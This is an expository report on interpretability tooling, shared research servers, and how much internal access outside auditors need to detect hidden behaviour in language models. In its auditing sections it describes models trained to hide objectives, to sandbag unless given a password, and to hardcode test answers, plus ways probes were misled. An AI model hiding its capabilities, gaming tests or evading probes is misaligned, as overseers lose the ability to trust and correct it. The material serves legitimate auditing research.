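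Korznikov and colleagues' results weaken earlier papers whose only evidence for a feature is a convincing description or an accurate single-feature probe, because a partly random dictionary might have produced the same result. They didn't test any released dictionaries, and they trained theirs on 500 million tokens, compared with 4–16 billion for Gemma Scope, so the study doesn't show that Google's features are meaningless. Outside groups can use modest compute to check whether their own findings have this problem, since each comparison dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one A100.

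## Laboratory infrastructure, open-source libraries and shared remote computing

A dictionary is only useful to someone who can run the model it describes and read the activations. With a small model, that takes a few lines of code and one GPU. A large model runs on many GPUs, sometimes across several machines, so researchers need software to find and collect the activations from a given layer. Anthropic built such software for its own staff years ago. Outside researchers now have free libraries that do much the same job and, for open models, a shared service to run them on.

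### What labs have described

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes Anthropic's tool, Garçon. A researcher supplies a name and the location of a saved model. Garçon determines how many GPUs the model needs, loads it and keeps it running. The researcher can then work from a notebook and attach a short function to any named point inside the model. The function receives the activations at that point and can save them or change them before the model continues. Garçon also provides access to the model's gradients and weights.

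The function runs on the server, next to the activations, which saves a lot of time. For example, to find the ten texts that most strongly activate each neuron, the function can keep a running top ten while millions of examples pass through the model, and return only the final lists. Elhage and colleagues say that sending back all the activations would be orders of magnitude slower. Garçon was only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied heavily on Anthropic's existing systems. By December 2021 the team used it for nearly all its interpretability work.

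Sparse autoencoders later created different engineering problems. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes one of them, which was shuffling 100 terabytes of activations. Originally, every job read the entire dataset, which eventually took days. In the new method, each job reads a share of the data, shuffles it and splits it into 100 files. The first files from all the jobs form one group, the second files another, and so on, so each group holds a hundredth of the data. The jobs repeat the process until a group fits in one machine's memory.

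The other problem was showing people what the features respond to. For each of millions of features, Anthropic's software searches 100 million tokens for those that activate it most strongly, adds a random sample of others that activate it, and prepares the surrounding text for a website for browsing the features. The interpretability team had 18 members at the time and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers, more than most university groups could recruit.

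Anthropic has also described automated investigators, such as the Claude agent that searched for a hidden motive in the auditing game. These agents can use only interpretability tools that a program can operate, so they benefit from the same infrastructure.

Most of this remains private. Elhage and colleagues invited other labs to get in touch but said that Garçon was closely tied to Anthropic's own code. The dictionaries for Claude are private too. Outsiders can read about the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes, but they can't trace a new prompt through the model. The published descriptions of the infrastructure date from 2021 and 2024, so Anthropic's current tools may be quite different.

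### The open libraries

Neel Nanda, who helped write the description of Garçon at Anthropic, went on to create TransformerLens, one of the main open libraries for reading and changing a language model's activations. It converts each supported model to a standard format, so the same name refers to the same part in every model. This conversion slows loading. In a test by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B, while three other libraries took 5 to 6 seconds. Once the model had loaded, patching took about the same time in all four libraries.

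NNsight, from David Bau's group, gives researchers access to a model's parts without changing its code, so it works with any model written in PyTorch, the software that most researchers use to build neural networks. But Llama and GPT-2 use different names for similar parts, so a script for one may fail on the other. *nnterp* (2025) presents an add-on that gives similar parts the same names across 21 model families, along with tests that catch many mismatches but may miss some. Researchers still can't read attention weights when a model uses some of the fastest attention code, such as FlashAttention, because it never stores the full set.

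The other three tools deal mainly with dictionaries. SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders, Neuronpedia is a website for browsing features, and circuit-tracer draws circuit maps of open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote circuit-tracer with Anthropic researchers as mentors, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built its interactive display.

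| Tool | Main use | Who built it | Connection to a frontier lab | What limits the size of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Reading and changing activations in language models | Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom | Nanda had worked on interpretability at Anthropic | The user's hardware |
| SAELens | Training and loading sparse autoencoders | Joseph Bloom and other contributors | Began outside the labs | The user's hardware |
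| NNsight | Reading and changing any PyTorch model | Bau's group at Northeastern University | Began at a university | The user's hardware, or a shared server's |
| circuit-tracer | Making circuit maps and testing them | Two Anthropic Fellows, with Decode Research | Method and mentors from Anthropic | Whether transcoders exist; the first examples had 1 and 2 billion parameters |
| Neuronpedia | Browsing features and circuit maps | Decode Research | Displays dictionaries and maps made with labs' methods | Which dictionaries others supply |

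The US National Science Foundation funds NNsight and its shared server. Open Philanthropy and other private funders have supported several of the researchers, and Anthropic's fellowship supported the two developers of circuit-tracer.

Outside researchers have software that can do most of what Garçon did in 2021. They differ more from the labs in which models they can apply it to. At launch, circuit-tracer mapped circuits in Gemma 2 2B using transcoders that Google had trained for that model, while Anthropic had already traced circuits in one of its commercial models. Extending circuit-tracer to a much larger open model would require training transcoders for it, which costs far more than changing the software.

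### Setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

NNsight can run an experiment on the researcher's own computer or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared service that Bau directs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompt "The truth is the" and three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

The MLP in each layer first calculates a long list of neuron values, then multiplies them by a matrix to get its output. The researcher sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 to 10 at the last token of the prompt. If $a_j$ is a neuron's normal value and $w_j$ is the direction it adds to the output, the output changes by

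$$\Delta o = \sum_{j \in \{394,\,5490,\,8929\}} (10 - a_j)\, w_j$$

The later layers then work with the changed output, and the model reverses its meaning, producing "lie" instead of "truth", for example. On NDIF, the experiment goes like this:

1. The researcher's laptop downloads an outline of the model, which lists its parts and their sizes but contains no weights.
2. The researcher writes three lines of code. The first gives the prompt and asks for remote execution, the second sets the neurons to 10, and the third saves the model's output. Nothing runs yet.
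3. NNsight converts the lines into an intervention graph, a list of the requested operations and the points where they connect to the model's own. The graph can use a value from an early layer to change a later one, but not the reverse, because the early layer would already have finished.
4. The laptop sends the graph to a server that has already loaded Llama.
5. The server runs the model up to layer 16, puts in the three values and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model is split across several GPUs, each one receives the whole graph and applies it to its own part.
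6. The server returns the saved output, and the laptop picks the word with the highest score.

The weights stay as they were, so the next user gets an unmodified model.

The saved output includes a score for each of Llama's roughly 128,000 possible tokens at each position in the prompt. For a five-token prompt at two bytes per score, that is about 1.3 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model. If the researcher selected the highest-scoring token on the server instead, the download would be a single number.

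NNsight has since changed how it handles the third step. According to its guide, it now extracts the user's code and runs it in a thread synchronized with the model, though the code researchers write looks much the same. NNsight, updated in November 2026, also comes with instructions for coding agents, so an outside researcher can have Claude Code write experiments on an open model.

### Why researchers share one copy

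Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, stores each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Its weights alone need

$$405 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 810 \text{ gigabytes}$$

of memory. A typical data-centre GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 11 of them, plus room for activations. Servers usually hold eight, so a group would need two servers. If ten groups each ran their own copy, they would need at least 110 GPUs, most of them idle while people read their results and rewrote their code.

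Loading the model also takes longer than many experiments. In the speed tests, NNsight took about 6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and a third of a second to patch a batch of 32 prompts. NDIF keeps models loaded, so users don't have to wait for loading. Sending the experiment over the network adds a roughly constant delay, but in tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, NDIF was faster than a local machine for models of about 3 billion or more.

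An earlier project, Petals, spread a model over volunteers' computers. It was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary use, but much slower for patching, because it had to send an activation to the researcher's computer and back to change it.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say Garçon can't safely share a model between users because it runs whatever code they send, while Elhage and colleagues say several people can use one Garçon server. Both can be true, since coworkers can trust each other's code more than strangers can. To limit this risk, NDIF originally accepted only a graph of known operations. Now that NNsight extracts the user's code, a public server presumably needs other protections, such as isolating each user's program from the rest of the machine.

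### What NDIF offers now

NDIF runs on part of Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer in Illinois. According to the project's *Cracking open AI's black box*, NDIF uses one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40s each. The page labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 "warm", which probably means users have to wait for the larger models to load.

Limited memory would explain this. Eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810, and R1 needs about 670 even at one byte per parameter, so the server can't hold both. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so they wouldn't fit even on their own. NDIF solves the hardware problem better for the largest open models of 2024 and early 2025 than for those of 2026.

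Users can also request models that aren't already loaded. NDIF (2025) invited researchers to a pilot that autumn, meant to let them load any model from the public site Hugging Face. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* now advertises loading on demand, including checkpoints saved during training. This could help researchers move to newer models as well as larger ones.

The service is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only people with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the NSF-funded computers, and only for research or teaching. People who don't write code can use Workbench, a browser version that opened to the public in October 2025.

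NDIF's home page mentions more than 110 papers that used NDIF or NNsight, and more than 100 universities and labs. These numbers show that the tools have a real community, but they are a poor measure of how many people use the server, because anyone can run NNsight on their own machine and the paper count includes any paper that did so.

### The European pilot

European researchers without an American collaborator needed a server of their own. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of one at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, which ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025 with technical advice from Bau's team. The organisers received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers in seven countries.

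The server had eight A6000 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. GPT-2 Small used one, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used two, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model used five. DeepSeek had trained both Llama models to reason like R1. The software couldn't put two models on the same GPU, so GPT-2 Small used a whole GPU even though it needs well under one gigabyte.

Use grew steadily and reached over 700 requests in one day near the end. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and some crashed when split across several GPUs. Downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes. Users could have avoided some downloads by summarising the activations on the server. However, Heithoff and colleagues note that the platform had no built-in way to train dictionaries remotely, so anyone who wanted to train one had to download the activations first.

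About half of respondents thought the service had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third said 30–50%, and one person said more than half. Those shares are consistent with only six responses, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants responded. The survey therefore shows that some researchers liked the service, but it is too small to estimate how much time a typical group would save.

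The participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and occasionally the 70-billion-parameter one. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on a good gaming graphics card, so much of the work didn't need a shared server. When Heithoff and colleagues asked what to add, users wanted even larger models and small recent ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3. The earlier survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues similarly found that many researchers kept using weak models after better ones came out.

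The team also tested the software on a university cluster with AMD processors, where most of the PyTorch code ran with small changes. Scheduling was a bigger obstacle, because the cluster lends out machines for fixed periods, while a shared model has to stay loaded between requests. Universities that already own suitable GPUs may still be unable to offer such a service without changing how they allocate them. Ansbach planned to keep its server open to selected users and was negotiating access to newer H200s at Heilbronn University.

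### Could it run on a closed model?

Anthropic's staff were using Garçon to run this kind of service on closed models in 2021. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say NDIF doesn't provide access to models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but that companies could adopt its design without publishing their weights. There doesn't seem to be a public example of a developer offering such a service to outsiders.

A developer would have to change NNsight and NDIF to use them with a closed model. NNsight starts by downloading an outline of the model, which for Claude would reveal the number and size of its layers, so Anthropic would need to replace the outline with a list of permitted access points. NDIF lets users work with a copy of the weights, which is harmless when the weights are already public. For a closed model, the server would have to refuse any request to read or save them.

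Limits on downloads would help too. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) suggests setting them so low that copying a large model would take many months or years, even if all users pooled their downloads. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, so copying it would take five and a half years if the server sent out no more than one gigabyte a day in total. A day's gigabyte could instead hold one layer's activations for about 62,000 tokens, at 8,000 activations per token. That is plenty for training a probe but far too little for training a dictionary, so researchers would have to train dictionaries on the company's servers, which the European pilot did not offer.

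The software that serves customers is another obstacle, because developers design it for speed and it normally returns only text. In an example from *OrigaMI* (2026), a program checks the activations at one layer for signs of a harmful request and, if it finds them, adds a refusal direction at a later layer while the model is still processing the same token. To support this, the serving software would have to run the check and the change in the right order without slowing down other users' requests.

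Some researchers think reading and steering a model's internals is especially hard when the model is split across GPUs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a way to do both at normal speed on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and describes earlier methods as "fundamentally incompatible" with the way large models run. That description seems too strong, since NDIF already ran interventions on split models and Garçon collected activations from several machines in 2021. The paper is more useful as evidence that researchers can work with split models quickly. Speed is important for monitoring a model while customers use it, but an academic can usually wait a few extra seconds. A developer could therefore set aside one slower copy for research and leave its commercial service unchanged.

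Some companies would need more new engineering than others. NNsight now works with vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models quickly, but still requires models written in PyTorch. A lab that uses something other than PyTorch would have to build its own version of NNsight or adapt an internal tool like Garçon.

Someone would also have to host the model. Bau imagines several hosts, including neutral ones that don't compete with the developers, and proposes the NSF service as the first. A neutral host might be more willing to approve research that could embarrass the developer. But the developer would have to hand over its weights, and a company that worries about theft may be reluctant to do that. A company could instead install NDIF's free server code on its own machines, and would then decide who gets an account.

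## How much internal access an outside auditor needs

A company that hosts a research server for outsiders must decide what to let them do on it. Several groups have studied this by giving auditors different kinds of access and comparing how often they reach the right answer. Looking at activations helped less than its supporters might expect, and some of the most useful kinds of access didn't involve activations.

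### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic asked four human teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it did so, like the model in the later test of natural language autoencoders. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

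The team that failed could use the model only through a programming interface. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the difference in results to access to the weights and the training data. But the game doesn't show which of the two mattered. Examining features and steering the model might have been enough, and so might searching the data, which is how Anthropic later confirmed the cause of language-switching in Opus 4.6. The comparison also includes only one unsuccessful team, which is a very small sample.

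To measure the value of weights and training data separately, someone would have to give one team only the weights and another only the data. Anthropic has made this easier by training a similar version of Llama 3.3 70B and releasing it with its training data. But people who know the answer can't play the game again, so researchers increasingly use AI investigators. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the original game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

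### Permission to train the model

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the same team of auditors got more access partway through. The organisers, from UK AISI, FAR AI and Anthropic, had a red team prepare five models, two that sandbagged, meaning they hid how capable they were, and three that didn't. The auditors had to tell them apart.

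In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes on the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked examples from Claude Opus 4.1. Training on one correct example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, so they caught the one they had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by flagging every model.

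Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Removing it is enough for many audits. An auditor testing whether a model could help build a weapon needs to know the model's best performance, and can investigate later whether it was hiding something. Training access also exposes less than interpretability access does. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, evaluators can train the model at AL2 but get its activations only at AL3.

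The probes detected deception in one sandbagger during the first phase. But the red team had taught models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, which also set off the probes. The auditors couldn't tell which alarms indicated deception and relied too heavily on the transcripts.

The sandbagging models performed well only when the prompt contained a password. Taylor and colleagues warn that training may undo this kind of sandbagging more easily than sandbagging that a model developed on its own. After the game, they found that sparse autoencoders and other probes showed promise, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

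### An AI investigator with different tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models by using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and made four versions of the model for each behaviour. Haiku could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

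With chat alone, Haiku succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used activations:

- Having the model continue raw text outside the chat format (58.0%).
- Having it write the user's next message (53.2%).
- Writing the beginning of its answer for it (51.6%).

These methods helped only when a second language model wrote a varied set of inputs and ran them all. When Haiku had to choose the inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone. A company could offer all three methods without revealing any activations, but an auditor would need more than an ordinary chat window.

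The white-box tools had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger kind. Steering towards honesty was the worst tool overall, with a 22.3% success rate, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led Haiku to follow false leads.

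Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but Haiku failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A human programmer might well have made the connection. But on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder raised Haiku's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16.

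The benchmark therefore shows how much a fairly inexpensive AI investigator learns from a model's internals, and an expert may learn much more. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces, so behaviour that develops during ordinary training could be harder to find with any of these tools.

### Trading access against data and compute

Goyal and colleagues separately vary how much of the model an auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make, and how much computing power goes into the analysis. Their auditor is a probe, and they measure computing power by its number of parameters. The probe starts with the model's outputs and then gets hidden layers one at a time, from last to first.

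Two of the three tasks are scored by AUROC. For lie detection, this is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting a swapped response | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models |
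| Queries | 4–100 per estimate | 1–1,400 per model | 100–3,000 per model |
| Probe parameters | 500–200,000 | 500–100,000 | About 1,200–30,000 |
| Gain from access | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | AUROC rises by about 0.19 | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further one |
| Gain from queries | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Little after about 100 | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
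| Gain from a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 | Little beyond the smallest | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |

The fairness gap measures how differently a classifier treats two groups on average:

$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\big|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for a person $x$, and $A$ is the person's group. The auditor can calculate $\Delta$ from the predictions alone, so it mainly needs more predictions.

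In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one query but reports the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the decision while leaving the model about equally confident. An auditor who sees only the decision can't do better than guess. On average, seeing the raw score adds 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer adds 0.06, the middle one adds almost nothing, and the first one adds 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose.

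This is a useful warning for anyone running experiments on a company's servers, but the developer in the test uses a simple deception, returning real activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues didn't test a developer who invents activations to match the query. The classifiers were also tiny, with five inputs and three hidden layers.

### Catching lies in four language models

The lie-detection task used Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered whether simple statements, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", were true. Its system prompt (background instructions that a user normally doesn't see) sometimes included an instruction to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. At the next level of access, it also received a summary of the probabilities the model had given to the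 words in the reply. After that, it received up to six hidden layers. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probe.

| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | With word probabilities, 3,000 | With one hidden layer, 3,000 | With six hidden layers, 3,000 | With one hidden layer, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.930 |
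| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.983 |

Adding more hidden layers after the first helped little. Three of the four models already scored above 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts. The layers also overlap, because the residual stream near the output can still contain much of what earlier layers added. Larger probes didn't help much either. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, did about as well as the best neural-network probes.

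These results give a rough exchange rate between access and data. Let $S$ be the probe's score, and let $k$ be how many times as many transcripts an auditor needs to make up for not seeing a hidden layer:

$$S(\text{outputs},\; k \times 100) = S(\text{outputs and one hidden layer},\; 100)$$

If the outputs include word probabilities, $k$ is about 10 for Mistral and 30 for Gemma. For Llama and Qwen, even 30 times as many transcripts weren't enough. A rule that sets the same access for every model could therefore require too much from one company and too little from another.

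The case for access to hidden layers is weaker than these numbers suggest, because the text-only probe was an unusually poor black-box auditor. It received compressed word counts, which contain very little information about whether Bishkek is a city. Every lie in this dataset was a wrong answer and every honest reply was a right one, so anyone with an encyclopedia could have told them apart almost perfectly without seeing any activations. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other audit methods may do better with the same resources.

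The hidden layers also had an unfair advantage because the researchers collected activations by running each conversation through the model again, including the instruction to lie. The probe wasn't given that instruction, but the researchers suggest the activations could carry signs of it. An auditor who could read the system prompt might not need the activations.

Collecting the activations for all four models took only 2.4 GPU-hours.

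### Lies the probe hasn't seen

A probe used in real audits has to catch lies that nobody has labelled in advance. Goyal and colleagues tested their trained probes on three other kinds of lie. With all six layers and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The table gives the results for text alone, then for all six layers, averaged over probe sizes. The dataset doesn't have every kind of lie for every model.

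| New kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.411 → 0.492 | 0.455 → 0.471 | 0.530 → 0.743 | – |
| Denying knowledge of a dangerous subject | 0.539 → 0.559 | 0.405 → 0.678 | 0.628 → 0.870 | – |
| Misdescribing its own character | 0.725 → 0.806 | – | – | 0.654 → 0.793 |

Access to the internals still beat text alone, but for the first kind of lie, word probabilities worked better than hidden layers. On Llama, the probe scored 0.570 with word probabilities and 0.492 when it also used all six layers. A few general statistics about confidence may apply to many kinds of lie, whereas a hidden layer has hundreds of values in which a probe can find patterns specific to its training examples. More data made this worse, lowering the average score on new lies with all six layers from 0.701 after training on 300 transcripts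 to 0.668 after 3,000.

Much of Qwen's 0.870 score could come from the probe detecting that the model had denied knowing something, whether or not the denial was true. When the researchers kept only replies that denied knowledge, the score fell to 0.624.

### Probes against black-box monitors

Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on whether probes beat monitors that only read text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites work in which probes did at least as well as text-only monitors at predicting from a model's reasoning whether its answer would be safe, and at catching models that lie in response to unsafe requests. It cites Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark as a contrary result. Goyal and colleagues report that Parrack and colleagues found white-box deception probes only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

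A fairer comparison lets the white-box monitor read the text too. The "black-to-white boost" is how much a monitor improves when it gets the probe's scores as well:

$$\text{boost} = \text{score}(\text{text and probe}) - \text{score}(\text{text alone})$$

If access to the activations barely improves an auditor's results, the company could keep the activations private without weakening that test. But even a large improvement doesn't prove that the auditor learned anything new from the internals. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a concern, raised by the Pando benchmark, that a white-box tool may only be better at getting the model to reveal what a good prompt would have revealed anyway. Pando tests for this by comparing models trained to explain themselves faithfully, not at all, or with a misleading rule.

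According to the same paper, earlier work found that access to internals helps less than hoped when the transcript already gives the answer. The main reason to ask for activations is therefore to catch lies that the transcript doesn't show. But a study of seven kinds of lie found that every detector did worst on those lies.

Better training data may make probes more reliable. *Telling FIBS* trains probes on what it calls the most diverse set of falsehoods so far, then tests them on long transcripts of agents at work and on models lying about a hidden goal. According to its subtitle, the probes detect sabotage effectively. If so, the poor results on unfamiliar lies may be partly due to narrow training data, and companies would have less reason to dismiss probes as too unreliable for outsiders to use.

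Most of the experiments also depend on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. It is the basis of Anthropic's public version of the auditing game, the sandbagging models and the main AuditBench results, and it is one of the four models in the lie-detection study. A company could repeat the lie-detection study on a closed model in a few days and publish the exchange rate, which would give both sides better evidence than results from Llama.

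## Who checks the developers' interpretability evidence

Most of the auditing experiments used open models, so anyone who doubts a result can download the model and run the probe again. Readers can't do that when a company reports what it found inside its own closed model. For example, Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of suspecting a test, without saying so, 6.5% of the time. Outsiders can't recalculate that figure with a stricter threshold or measure how often the same tools give false positives.

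Outside researchers can try a company's interpretability method on an open model or persuade the company to give them access. They made progress on both in 2026.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic argued in a paper that Claude keeps a small, changing set of unspoken words active while it works on a problem. The company compared this to the "global workspace", a neuroscience theory in which a thought becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it at once. Outsiders can rebuild the tool behind the paper, called the Jacobian lens, so the tool matters more here than whether the comparison is right.

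The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either next or later in the text. Let $h_\ell$ be the list of activations at layer $\ell$, and $u_t$ the vector that the model stores for token $t$. The lens gives each token a score:

$$\text{score}_\ell(t) = u_t \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

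$J_\ell$ is a Jacobian, a table of gradients that shows how much each activation near the end of the model changes when an activation in layer $\ell$ changes slightly. Researchers average it over many prompts and over the current and later words. "Norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before it picks a word. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats activations from the middle of the model as if they came from the end.

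Given the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model seems to retrieve facts about Jordan as soon as it processes his name, several words before it has to output "basketball". The lens should therefore be able to find "basketball" at the word "Jordan". But it can only find concepts that match a single token, so it would miss an idea that takes a phrase to express.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already criticised sparse autoencoders as less useful than hoped, so his opinion of a new tool carries some weight. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) calls the lens useful but limited. He expects it to suggest explanations for strange behaviour but also to raise many false alarms.

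He also found that it takes little compute. Anthropic averaged across 1,000 prompts but found in its own tests that 10 worked almost as well. Nanda's group built a rough version for an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs. A natural language autoencoder for the much smaller Gemma-3-27B took about 580 GPU-hours. Anthropic released its code, and Neuronpedia (2026) offers ready-made lenses for 12 open models. *JLence* is a version that one developer wrote from scratch and ran on a single Mac.

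### What held up on Qwen

Nanda worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two researchers he was mentoring. They built their main lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, then repeated some of Anthropic's experiments.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping one concept for another to change what the model reports | Weak effect in the right direction |
| Asking the model to think about something while it does another task | Moderate success |
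| Looking for a distinct band of "workspace" layers | Similar pattern, but less clear |
| Finding and swapping concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Finding the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
| Finding words associated with a prompt | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Swapping the middle step in a chain of facts | Worked, but swapping the final answer worked better |
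| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda writes that his group replicated the core claims. Anthropic invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues and published them with the paper. Its introduction to them describes Nanda's work as a replication of "some of our findings", which fits the table better. Nanda gives particular weight to the chains of facts, the rhymes and the arithmetic when he explains why the original paper convinced him, but those are the experiments that failed or gave an unclear result on Qwen.

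Partial success on the chains of facts can be hard to interpret. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". If a researcher swaps the direction for France with the one for another country and the answer changes to that country's capital, the model may have used this hidden middle step, or the directions for France and Paris may be so similar that the swap changed the answer directly. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked significantly better than swapping the capital, which counts against the second explanation. In Qwen, swapping the capital always worked better.

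Nanda suspects that his group's questions were too easy, and that the other two failures came from mistakes in the experiments or from Qwen being a weaker model. These explanations are plausible, so a failure on an open model does little to weaken a claim about Claude, just as a success supports it only modestly.

The group did find something that wasn't in Anthropic's paper. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and the lens picked up phrases meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences such as crossword clues and lines of verse. Steering against these phrases made Qwen more likely to miss a pun or stop rhyming. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from two hand-picked prompts for each kind of task and because steering can damage a model in other ways. Still, the finding is a good argument for letting many people use a method, since Anthropic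 could not have seen these phrases in a model that lacks tokens for them.

### How independent the reviewers were

Nanda works at Google, which competes with Anthropic and has no obvious reason to promote its research, and he reported his failures. But he used to work at Anthropic, which asked him to write the review and sent him an advance draft. He also says he already suspected that models had a working memory of this kind, so he needed less evidence than a sceptic would.

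Nanda's group had some freedom to decide what counted as success. Its word-association test accepted only one correct answer per prompt, and the scores were low. Nanda still judged that the result had replicated, because relevant words ranked well above others in the examples the group inspected. He may be right, but his judgment would be more convincing if the group had set the criterion for success beforehand.

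The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, while the company was still changing its report, partly in response to their questions. Peer review often improves a paper this way, but Anthropic chose these reviewers itself, whereas a journal's editor would normally choose them.

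Someone apparently uninvited ran one of the stricter public tests. In the comments on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, this person describes using Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model was secretly following hints, with a standard for success set in advance. The lens scored 0.746, while a program that only counted the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was too small to meet the standard.

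On control examples with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591, with a reported uncertainty range of 0.532 to 0.659. That range is entirely above 0.5, the usual score for guessing, but the commenter calls the result chance-level and concludes that the lens didn't falsely detect hidden behaviour. The lens may have picked up some irrelevant pattern, so its false alarms need more study.

The part of Anthropic's paper that matters most for safety describes what Anthropic found in Claude using the lens during tests of blackmail, deception and similar behaviour. Experiments on Qwen could not check these findings, so Nanda could only assess the cases as a reader. He was impressed by one in which the lens output suggested that the model had mistaken something in its prompt for a prompt injection (planted instructions), an explanation he hadn't thought of himself.

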